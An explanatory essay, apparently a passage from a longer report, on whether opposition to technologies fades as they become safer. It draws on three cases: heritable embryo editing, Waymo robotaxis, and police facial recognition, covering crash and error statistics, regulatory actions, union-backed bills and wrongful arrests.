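Scientists developed the gene-editing tool CRISPR in the early 2010s. It finds and cuts a chosen stretch of DNA, and the cell then repairs the cut. Doctors now use it to treat sickle cell disease. Such treatments change only the patient's body cells, so a mistake should not be passed on to the patient's children. But changes to an embryo can reach every cell, including the future child's eggs or sperm.

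The editing tool sometimes cuts the wrong place, or cuts the right place but leaves it badly repaired. It may also edit only some of an embryo's cells, a problem called mosaicism. Doctors can safely remove only a few cells for testing before a pregnancy, so an embryo can pass the test and still carry errors in its other cells. A 2020 report found it "difficult to envision" a test that would settle whether an embryo has such errors, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026).

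Between 2015 and 2023 expert bodies set out conditions for using the technique five times.

| | On safety | On society | On trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| International summit, 2015 | Safety and efficacy issues resolved | Broad consensus that the use is appropriate | Irresponsible until then |
| US National Academies, 2017 | Credible data on risks and benefits | Continuing public input | Might be allowed after much more research |
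| International summit, 2018 | Risks addressed | Attention to effects on society | Still irresponsible, but time to plan a route |
| International commission, 2020 | Strict scientific criteria | Society decides that it is acceptable | Not yet safe, but here is a road map |
| International summit, 2023 | Evidence of safety and efficacy before any pregnancy | Public discussion and policy debate concluded | Unacceptable for now |

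The National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) made broad societal consensus a separate requirement from safety, so even a perfectly safe edit would have been irresponsible if society remained divided. David Baltimore, who chaired the organising committee, and Paul Berg, a member, had both signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, which was confined to accidents. On paper, the new requirement gave people who opposed editing on principle something close to a veto. The committee never said how to measure consensus, and it wanted heritable editing "revisited on a regular basis".

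The requirement for consensus lasted a little over a year. The National Academies' *Human Genome Editing* (2017) said that trials might be permitted under ten criteria. Under several of these, doctors could use editing only to prevent a serious disease, only when a couple had no reasonable alternative, and only to change a gene into a version that healthy people commonly have. But the report replaced consensus with "ongoing participation and input by the public", and a government can invite public input and then ignore it.

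The 2017 committee was unusually open about expecting people to accept its criteria for different reasons. Some would want the medical benefits, and others would think the rules strict enough to prevent the harms they feared. Opponents might even conclude that no trial could ever meet the criteria, and anyone who accepted them for that reason was relying on researchers to fail.

Critics doubted that the U.S. National Academies' criteria would do much to restrict reproductive genome editing. The commentary *Reproductive genome editing and the U.S. National Academies Report* argued that the criteria were so vague that they would permit it widely, beginning with the first, "absence of reasonable alternatives".

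### He Jiankui checks the boxes

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. A Chinese court convicted him of illegal medical practice and sentenced him to three years in prison.

He Jiankui told an international summit in Hong Kong that he had followed the 2017 guidelines, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for Do-Over for Rules on Creating “CRISPR Babies”*. He had already cited the US National Academies as his authority in a March 2017 ethics proposal, according to an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that campaigns against heritable editing. His claim to have followed the guidelines was absurd, since there are simpler ways to protect a child from HIV and nobody had overseen the work properly.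 But when no regulator enforces a list of criteria, researchers are left to judge for themselves whether they have met them.

The experiment was the worst breach of the rules up to then. In the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), the summit's organisers called it irresponsible and listed its failings. They also said it was time to plan for legitimate use by defining a "translational pathway" toward trials, meaning the steps from laboratory research to patients.

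J. Benjamin Hurlbut, the critic of Asilomar's legacy, asked in HPPR's *Scientists say gene-edited babies claim is wake-up call for world* (2018) why one man crossing a line made it urgent to agree on how others should cross it. He thought people should be asking whether to cross it at all. The organisers could reply that rogue scientists were a reason to write clearer rules, and that a flat refusal might push the work to countries without rules. That reply has some force, but it assumes that the line should be crossed, which is what Hurlbut wanted people to question.

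Other scientists wanted a formal pause. In an article the Genetic Literacy Project republished as *Why we need a 3-year moratorium on gene-edited babies* (2018), one of them said earlier expert reports had been too permissive. In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a global moratorium of perhaps five years, after which each country would decide for itself. They included Berg, who had also called for a moratorium 45 years earlier.

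### Companies and a ten-year moratorium

In 2025 at least three American companies, Manhattan Genomics, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive, expressed interest in editing embryos for pregnancies. The first two have since closed because of money problems and internal conflict, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, started Origin Genomics in March 2026. The company aims to prove that the benefits of editing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks, according to *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026).

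The science has also advanced. In 2026 a group including Dieter Egli of Columbia University reported changing two genes in human embryos with base editing, a newer method that swaps single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. One member of the group said the biggest success was avoiding abnormal numbers of chromosomes. The group wrote that clinical use "remains premature", according to the Center for Genetics and Society. Robin Lovell-Badge, a British biologist who helped organise all three summits, told Undark that the technique was not safe enough yet but was "definitely getting there".

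The case for medical use is narrower than the companies imply on their websites. Most couples at risk can already use IVF and choose an embryo without the disease. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, described in Undark, estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve couples who would pass the disease to every embryo. The number is larger elsewhere, with perhaps thousands of such couples with sickle cell disease in sub-Saharan Africa. At a 2025 meeting in California, the biotechnology founder Max Berry concluded from the small numbers that heritable editing was only for enhancement, and said most people in the room wanted smarter babies. Perfectly safe editing would make enhancement more likely, so people who object to enhancement have more reason to worry if the technology works than if it fails.

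In May 2025, three organisations for scientists and companies in gene and cell therapy asked for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*). They said that heritable editing was too dangerous, that there was no compelling medical need for it, and that the world lacked the rules and ethical agreement to proceed. They also had an interest to protect, since their members develop treatments for patients already born and they feared that a disaster with edited babies would discredit the whole field.

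*Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) repeated those reasons in August. Two months earlier, *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (Knoepfler, 2026) had asked for a temporary moratorium in response to the Columbia work. These opponents are mostly conditional, and it is unclear what they would say in 2035 if the tools were safe. By contrast, a different summit, which Hurlbut helped to organise, called in May 2025 for an international charter on human dignity, according to *Global Observatory for Genome Editing 2025* (Spiked Media, 2025).

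### Barrier or route?

The strongest barriers so far have been laws, and most of them don't depend on safety. Since late 2015, Congress has included in its annual spending bills a provision that stops the FDA from considering a trial with edited embryos. Hurlbut thinks this "held a line" while people argued. In Europe, 29 countries have ratified the Oviedo Convention, a treaty that forbids heritable genetic changes. The *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* says that governments adopted their bans to protect human rights and equality and to prevent a new eugenics, as well as to protect children. All of these laws would remain in force if editing tools improved, although the American one lapses if Congress leaves it out of a spending bill.

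The expert reports that said "not yet safe" each told researchers what evidence was missing and left open the possibility of approval. Companies have set out to supply that evidence, and Origin Genomics describes its purpose in almost the same terms as the reports. MIT Technology Review's *Who has the authority to say yes or no to gene-modified babies?* observed that scientists at expert meetings rarely say "No, never" to a field of research, because they want to protect their freedom from regulation.

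Progress has been slow. In eleven years no official body has approved a trial, and the 2023 summit asked for more public debate than its predecessor had. People who object only to the danger can regard this as the process working properly, but those who object to redesigning descendants lost a little more of the argument with each report and got delay in return.

### Did cloning's opponents win only because it never became safe?

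The danger of human cloning and heritable gene editing helped the coalitions against them by keeping nearly all scientists opposed. No healthy cloned child ever appeared in a newspaper, as Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, had.

Heritable editing and human cloning are both unsafe, but editing has attracted investors, a road map and a decade of summits about how to proceed. Cloning has attracted almost none of this, even after scientists cloned monkeys. Danger alone doesn't explain the difference, which probably comes from what people think each technique is for. In a 2020 Pew survey that Undark cites, majorities in all 20 countries approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease, although majorities in 16 of them also called research on gene editing a misuse of technology. Cloning offers few parents anything they can't get another way. Kass himself noted that demand was extremely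 low, though Panos Zavos, a fertility specialist who planned to clone a child, claimed to have thousands of e-mailed requests.

If cloning became safe, opponents would probably lose some support but keep a majority for a long time. Their legal position in the United States is weaker than their public support. The FDA says nobody may try to clone a child without the agency's permission, which it would refuse because of unresolved safety questions. A safe technique would remove that reason, and opponents would then need a federal law against cloning, which they failed to pass when almost everyone agreed with them.

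## Self-driving cars as the crash record improves

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest American service of robotaxis, or self-driving taxis. Opponents of cloning never had to face a long run of healthy cloned children, but robotaxi operators must report their crashes to the federal government, and the figures now show that the cars have a much better crash record on city streets than human drivers.

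### Tempe and San Francisco

In March 2018 a self-driving test car belonging to Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark street in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object or a bicycle, and it restarted its prediction of her path each time. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. Arizona suspended Uber's tests, and Uber sold its self-driving business in 2020. In surveys by AAA, a motorists' association, the share of American drivers who were afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63 percent in late 2017 to 73 percent after the crash.

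The second crash came in October 2023, when a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits, giving as one reason that the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. Better software could have prevented the dragging, but the concealment gave people a reason to doubt any company's account of its own safety.

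Two months before the Cruise crash, state regulators let Cruise and Waymo charge fares in San Francisco at all hours, despite objections from city officials. Opponents of the decision had different goals.

| Group | Main complaints by 2023 | Would safer cars have ended them? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety advocates, such as Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety | No federal test that a car had to pass before carrying the public | Mostly, given independent proof |
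| San Francisco officials | Cars blocked fire engines and buses, and the city had no power over them | Only the blocking |
| Drivers' unions, such as the Teamsters | Lost jobs, and danger to the public | Only the danger |
| Residents | Fear of being hit, stalled cars, cameras, more traffic | For some residents |

One group of residents, Safe Street Rebel, disabled robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their hoods. Its members wanted fewer cars of any kind and more buses and bicycles, so they would have objected to robotaxis even if the vehicles never hit anyone.

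### The record after 271 million miles

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts every crash that involved one of its cars, whoever was at fault.

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Range allowing for chance (95%) |
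|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The ranges are approximate and are based on the number of Waymo crashes in each row (about 183, 80 and 3). The last range is the widest because it is based on only three crashes.

The human rates come from police records in the same counties, weighted toward the neighborhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward to account for the injury crashes that people never report to the police, about 32 percent of the total. Without that correction, the first reduction would be about 74 percent. The human average also includes drunk and speeding drivers, so a careful driver does better than the human rates in the table. None of the five areas gets much snow.

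Insurers have also compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. According to TechSpot, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles between 2021 and 2024, 68 percent lower than the human rate of 4.06. The comparison covered roughly 50 million miles.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier study that found an 80 percent lower injury rate for Waymo after only 7.1 million miles. Waymo has since driven 38 times as far, and the estimate has barely changed, although the cities and methods have. The record has improved mainly because the additional miles make the lower rate harder to attribute to chance.

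Fatal crashes are far harder to compare than injury crashes because they are so rare. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American fatal crash rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. Human drivers would have about 1,000 injury crashes over the distance Waymo has covered, but only three or four fatal ones. If robotaxis halved the fatal crash rate, the expected number would fall to about two, and chance alone often produces a gap of that size.

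In a 2016 study, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo's fleet has driven nearly that far, but it has been involved in a fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in one of the others. Nobody blamed the robotaxi, but a count that ignores fault has to include the crash. Waymo accepts that it does not yet have enough miles for a comparison and reports deaths together with serious injuries.

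### School buses and freeways

Regulators have continued to find faults that the crash rates hardly reflect. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, describes one incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). In January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. Its software then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Michigan. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed it illegally, and nobody was hurt.

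Waymo had finished a software fix for this fault two months earlier. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the fix works, saying that most of the reported incidents had happened after it. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records that investigators opened another case in January after a robotaxi struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica, California.

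Waymo has had worse trouble on freeways. It recalled thousands of cars in June after some drove past closure signs into construction zones, CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In November, three more cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near San Francisco, and another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. The DMV banned Waymo from California's freeways starting November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

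Waymo then took its cars off freeways nationwide. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) described two recalls that each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. One was for cars failing to stay stopped when a police officer signalled, which Waymo had already fixed. The other was for cars entering closed freeway lanes, which Waymo could not yet prevent except by keeping them off freeways.

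The freeway ban is consistent with the crash rates, because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and the recalled cars had hit nobody there. California has in effect accepted robotaxis on city streets and rejected them on freeways for now, so anyone who opposes them for safety reasons in December 2026 can cite a regulator. The reliability objection is therefore nearly answered for ordinary city driving but still open elsewhere.

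### Who moved

GrowSF, a local political group friendly to the technology industry, found that support for robotaxis among San Francisco voters rose from 44 percent in September 2023 to 67 percent in July 2025. The first poll came before the Cruise crash, so the rise isn't just a recovery from it. By 2025 many voters had ridden in a Waymo or seen hundreds of them pass, which may have persuaded them more than crash rates did.

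Opinion changed less in the rest of the country. In AAA's survey of early 2025, 61 percent of drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, about the same as before the Tempe crash, and 13 percent trusted one. Most of these drivers lived in places with no robotaxis.

The Pew Research Center found in 2017 that 87 percent of Americans favored requiring a person in the driver's seat who could take over in an emergency. That rule would now ban robotaxis, but hardly anyone had seen a car without a driver in 2017, and respondents probably wanted the rule as a precaution. In a newer poll, pollsters would have to mention the crash record to distinguish people who would accept driverless cars if they were shown to be safe from people who would oppose them anyway.

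San Francisco's government changed course after its newly elected mayor, Daniel Lurie, took office in 2025. He invited Waymo onto Market Street, which is closed to most private cars. In July 2026 the city's leaders supported a bill in Congress for national standards to keep robotaxis out of the way of emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). The fire department had complained about this problem earlier, and the city was now asking for rules that Waymo could follow.

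Other residents raised new objections. Police can ask for recordings from the cars' cameras, which can then be used as evidence against anyone on the street. Cars driving empty between passengers add to traffic. When a Waymo killed KitKat, a well-known shop cat, in October 2025, Jackie Fielder, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, called for a state law that would let voters in each county decide whether to allow robotaxis. Better driving would prevent such deaths but leave that decision with the state.

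Safety advocates still ask for federal standards, and no large drivers' union, including the Teamsters, has withdrawn its opposition. Most people who changed sides were individual voters with little to lose from robotaxis.

### A human in the vehicle

The Teamsters, who represent truck and delivery drivers, have asked California for several years to require a person on board self-driving vehicles. The legislature twice passed such a rule for heavy trucks, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2023 and 2024. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 33* (2025) describes a later, narrower bill that would have banned vehicles without a human operator from delivering goods to homes and businesses, with fines of up to $25,000 per delivery.

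The state Assembly passed AB 33 by 57 votes to 7, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 33* (2025). A senator then had it moved to the inactive file in September 2025, and LegiScan's *CA AB33* lists no later action.

The bill was worded as a safety measure, warning of "complex algorithms that can be prone to unforeseen errors and failures", according to Safety+Health's *California bill would require human operators in autonomous delivery vehicles*. The California State Assembly (2025) announced that legislators would review the safety data before allowing driverless deliveries, so the ban would have worked as a moratorium.

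The union openly sought to protect jobs as well as safety. After the committee hearing, The Trucker (2025) quoted Teamsters official Peter Finn accusing investors of seeking profit "at the expense of public safety and middle-class careers". Finn had said of the 2024 bills, in the trade publication AJOT, that safe roads and "our livelihoods are issues that everyone can get behind".

The bill's scope follows jobs more closely than danger. It exempted meals for immediate consumption and did not cover robotaxis. A van is equally dangerous whether it carries a pizza or a parcel, but many Teamsters deliver parcels and few deliver pizza. Legislators may have had another reason for the exemption, since small sidewalk robots often carry food.

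SB 1246, a 2026 bill, applied the same idea to people who assist robotaxis remotely. It would have required at least one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), so a company with 900 cars on the road would have needed at least 300 workers on duty. The workers would have had to be in the United States and hold a California license, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. The bill's sponsor wanted a person to respond immediately when something went wrong. The legislature sent the bill to Newsom.

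Safety was a real reason to add staff. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymos stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked streets while their requests for help piled up. The safety case for basing staff in the United States is weaker, since the assistant who gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus was in Michigan. SB 1246 would have protected the public and created jobs, and its supporters didn't have to say which mattered more to them.

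In August 2026 the Teamsters sued California over new rules for self-driving trucks. The union said the rules could eventually put about 400,000 people out of work, according to *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026). The headline of Carscoops' *Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs* (2026) gives half that number. Both figures are predictions by an interested party, but a better safety record would only strengthen the union's complaint about jobs.

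### Boston, New York and other cities

In 2025 Boston city councillors proposed an ordinance that would require a "human safety operator" in every self-driving vehicle. Drivers then won a larger victory at the state level. Governor Maura Healey had planned to permit driverless ride services through an economic development bill. Her administration dropped the plan in spring 2026 after meeting with labor leaders, including some from the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers. Wilkins (2026) credits the drivers in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, citing the *Boston Globe*. A transport consultant told the newspaper that unions were "a pretty substantial voting bloc".

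New York's unions had less to ask for, because state law already required a person in the car. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing robotaxis outside New York City. She withdrew the plan in February because the legislature did not support it. In both states, drivers only had to stop politicians from changing the law, which is usually easier than passing a ban.

In September 2026, Minneapolis considered requiring robotaxis to carry a human "safety monitor" paid at least the minimum wage. Rogelberg (2026), in *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*, attributed the proposal to public concern, while Hughes (2026), in *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*, thought it was motivated more by protecting drivers' jobs than by safety. The job title suggests a concern for safety, but the wage rule suggests that protecting jobs was also a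 motive.

A bill in Washington, DC, is more direct about what workers want. *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) reports that a revised version from November would let robotaxi companies in while giving human ride-hailing drivers the right to bargain collectively. It would also limit each company to 200 vehicles and set a deadline for wheelchair-accessible ones. Like the nurse in the care-robot example, drivers might accept the technology in return for protection and a say. The bill addresses a distributional objection without recasting it as a safety concern, although it may also lead to a fight over whether 200 is the right number.

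### How safe is safe enough?

Many people with no job at stake also want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers before they will use them. For *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan ran three studies with 4,566 participants to learn why, and found two main causes.

Algorithm aversion is a tendency to trust a machine less than a person even when the machine performs better. Most drivers also think they are better than average. If the average driver has four injury crashes per million miles and a woman believes her own rate is two, a car with a rate of three would be safer than the average driver, but she would see it as 50 percent more dangerous than driving herself.

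She may be right that she is safer than the average driver, because a minority of drunk and reckless drivers cause a large share of crashes. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is also below her own estimate. In a 2019 survey in China, Peng Liu and colleagues found that people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. Waymo's cars have five to six times fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, so they already meet that standard on city streets.

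Some of the extra demand is reasonable. A pedestrian never agreed to share the road with a robotaxi, and people generally accept more risk from things they choose. A bad line of code can also run in 4,488 cars at once, far more than a bad human driver can control. Engineers can correct all the cars at once too, but the school-bus incidents after Waymo's fix suggest that this doesn't always work.

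A second RAND study, which Waymo cites, modelled the introduction of self-driving cars that were only slightly safer than human drivers, and found that this would prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones. That conclusion depends on the public tolerating crashes while the cars improve, but Cruise lost its permits after one crash and the misleading account it gave of it.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan found these attitudes hard to change and suggested that the industry may have emphasised safety too much. If they are right, some people who say they are waiting for proof will still be reluctant after they get it. These people are conditional opponents whose condition is very hard to meet, and they have no organised movement. Rising support in San Francisco suggests that experience can satisfy at least some of them.

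### The weakness of principled objections

Few people have argued that it is wrong for a machine to drive. The closest thing to a principled objection concerned cars that must choose whom to hit. In 2016 the same three researchers reported in *Science* that people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save several pedestrians, but preferred to ride in cars that would protect their passengers. This dilemma attracted much academic attention and led to arguments about how to program the cars, but no large campaign tried to ban them because of it.

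A government could easily accommodate the concern, as Germany has. In 2017 an official German ethics commission said that software must never choose victims by age, sex or other personal features. Germany wrote that principle into a 2021 law that also allowed driverless cars on public roads. Safe Street Rebel's objection to more cars is more fundamental, but it applies almost equally to human-driven cars, so it gives a city little reason to ban only driverless ones.

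Principled objections to self-driving cars were weak from the start, unlike in the disputes over embryos and cloning, probably because people already accept the purpose of a taxi and because many other machines already steer themselves. The objections that have lasted are mostly about who gains and who loses. Unions supply the opposition's money and members, and in Massachusetts and New York the drivers' side has kept the law it wanted.

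This test is still incomplete because the cars have unsolved faults that the unions can honestly keep citing. If Waymo corrects how its cars behave on freeways and around school buses, California's regulators will have no reason to keep their ban, but a driver in Boston will have as much reason as before to keep robotaxis out.

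## Facial recognition after error rates fell

Facial recognition software identifies people by comparing images of their faces. Many people thought it was wrong for the police to be able to identify anyone who walked down a street, whereas few objected in principle to a machine driving a taxi. But the best-known evidence against facial recognition was about its mistakes.

### What *Gender Shades* tested

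Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist classified each person's skin type. In spring 2017 the two researchers ran the photographs through software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed whether each face was male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, reported these error rates:

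| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

A company could have hidden the problem by publishing only its overall accuracy of 88 to 94 percent. The South African photographs were of similar quality for everyone, yet Microsoft's software made mistakes on them only with darker-skinned women, so bad photographs did not explain the gap.

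The software Buolamwini and Gebru tested guessed a person's sex and did not match identities. A program can mistake a woman for a man and still correctly match two photographs of her. Their study left identification to future research, but people sometimes cite its error rates as if a third of police searches for Black women went wrong.

### False matches and missed matches

A recognition program gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and its operator chooses the minimum score that counts as a match. Raising that minimum reduces false matches, which link two different people, but increases missed matches, which fail to link two photographs of the same person. At a passport gate a missed match usually means a delay, while in a police search a false match can put the wrong person in jail.

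The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, has tested facial recognition programs for years. In 2014 the best one failed to find the right person in about 4 percent of searches. By 2018 the figure was 0.2 percent, in a database of 26.6 million photographs.

Patrick Grother, who works on the tests, asked in a June 2026 talk whether face recognition was a solved problem. According to *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a search will succeed every time if it uses a recent leading program, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality is reasonable. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself among images of 12 million other people, and current programs found it from later photographs of him, including one in full profile.

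Errors are still common with very poor images, photos taken many years apart, children and people with facial injuries, and identical twins remain hard to tell apart. When one image is only a few dozen pixels wide, two strangers can get a high similarity score, so a blurry still from a shop camera may produce a false match instead of no match.

False match rates also still differ between demographic groups. For one program that Grother described, tested on men aged 20 to 35, the rate ranged from 1 in 24,000 between men born in Eastern Europe to 1 in 1,550 between men born in West Africa. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a program that wrongly flagged East Asian women about 200 times as often as Eastern European women. NIST warns that such ratios depend partly on who is in the database. The database in this test held 3.4 times as many East Asian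 women as Eastern European women, which created more chances for false matches but explains only a small part of the gap. With another program, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

Poor photography causes many missed matches, but NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false match rates differ between demographic groups even in good portraits, so better lighting won't remove these differences. They sometimes arise because developers trained the program on too few faces from a group. Developers can correct much of this. NIST found in 2019 that the most equitable programs were also among the most accurate, so police could choose one that was both.

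### Why police still arrest the wrong people

Detectives searching for a suspect often set no minimum similarity score, so the program lists the closest faces in the database for a person to review, however weak the resemblance. If the culprit is not in the database, everyone on the list is innocent, and a better program may find a more convincing lookalike.

Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police detained her for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* includes her case and counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in the United States by March 2026. In June, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number above a dozen. It reported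 that police arrested Richard Dillon even though he told them he had been more than 300 miles from the crime. These counts don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches police run or how many victims never learn why officers suspected them.

A Tennessee woman spent six months in jail after a false match, and she alleges that police in North Dakota had no other evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months*). Police in Jacksonville, Florida, also treated lists of candidates as grounds for arrest (McConvey, 2026, *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*). More accurate software might have prevented some of these matches, but checking an alibi could have prevented an arrest even after a false match.

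Courts have begun to require corroboration of facial recognition matches. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio, who had been arrested for check fraud, sue a detective over the arrest. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The ruling concerns weak evidence and does not address the idea, more common in debates about autonomous weapons, that a machine should never decide a person's fate.

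Lower error rates have therefore largely answered the reliability objection for the best programs working from good photographs, but not for policing as a whole. The problem also doesn't count as solved, because the groups that raised it have not accepted that the risk is small enough.

### The alliance of 2019 to 2021

The bias finding gave several groups a shared argument. Racial justice groups feared that Black people would suffer most from false arrests. Civil libertarians objected to the tracking itself, but evidence of bias helped them persuade people who did not share their views on privacy. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of every member of Congress through Amazon's software, which wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots.

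In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police from using facial recognition. The city said it worried that surveillance tools might be too intrusive (Mehrotra, 2019, *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*). About 18 cities had bans by the end of 2020, and five more followed in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*.

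Companies joined the coalition in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, citing mass surveillance and racial profiling. Amazon paused police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police until a federal law governed the technology. Amazon and Microsoft wanted rules, which put them closer to the conditional opponents than to the civil libertarians. They also lost little by holding back, since police could still buy from specialist firms.

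In December 2020 New Orleans passed its own ban. The same month, Boston Celtics players were urging legislators to act, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition legislation rolls on in New Orleans and Oakland*. Two years later EPIC (2022), a privacy group, joined a coalition whose letter defending the New Orleans ban cited racial bias, civil liberties, data breaches and a lack of evidence that the tools reduced crime. Better software would have answered the argument about racial bias and perhaps the one about crime.

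### Critics who expected it to work

Some critics thought the focus on bias was a mistake. In 2017 the programmer Nabil Hassein wrote that he saw no reason to want software to recognize Black faces better when police would use it against Black people. Zoé Samudzi made a similar argument in the *Daily Beast* in 2019. *Gender Shades* had recommended more inclusive collections of faces for testing software, and these writers worried about who would benefit once developers fixed the errors.

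In 2018 the law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger called facial recognition "the perfect tool for oppression" and argued for a complete ban. They feared that people would behave differently in public if they thought the authorities could identify them anywhere. In *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says it has long considered police use too dangerous "whether it is fully accurate or not".

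These critics thought greater accuracy made the problem worse, because a government that can reliably identify protesters can more easily punish them.

### Scanning 100,000 faces

Suppose police scan 100,000 people outside a stadium against a watchlist. Twenty of them are on the list, and the software finds 18. The false-match rate is the chance that someone not on the list sets off an alert.

| | Rate of 1 in 10,000 | Rate of 1 in 100,000 |
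|---|---|---|
| People scanned | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wanted people correctly flagged | 18 | 18 |
| Other people wrongly flagged | 10 | 1 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 64% | 95% |

(NIST distinguishes this rate from the chance of error in a single comparison of two photographs. If 1 in 10,000 were the rate for each comparison and the watchlist held 1,000 photographs, the software would wrongly flag about 9,500 people.)

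The improvement cuts false alerts from ten to one, sparing nine people a mistaken stop, so it answers most of the reliability objection. It does less about inequality, because far fewer people are affected but the disparity between groups stays the same. If the error rate is ten times higher for one half of the crowd than for the other, that half gets about nine of the ten false alerts from the old software and still has a 91 percent chance of getting the one false alert from the new software.

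Fewer errors do not resolve the privacy objection, because the police still scan 100,000 people. If the police respond to the lower error rate by running ten times as many scans, they will scan a million people and wrongly flag ten, as many as before. Greater accuracy also does nothing for people who object to how the police choose names for the watchlist.

### American bans under pressure

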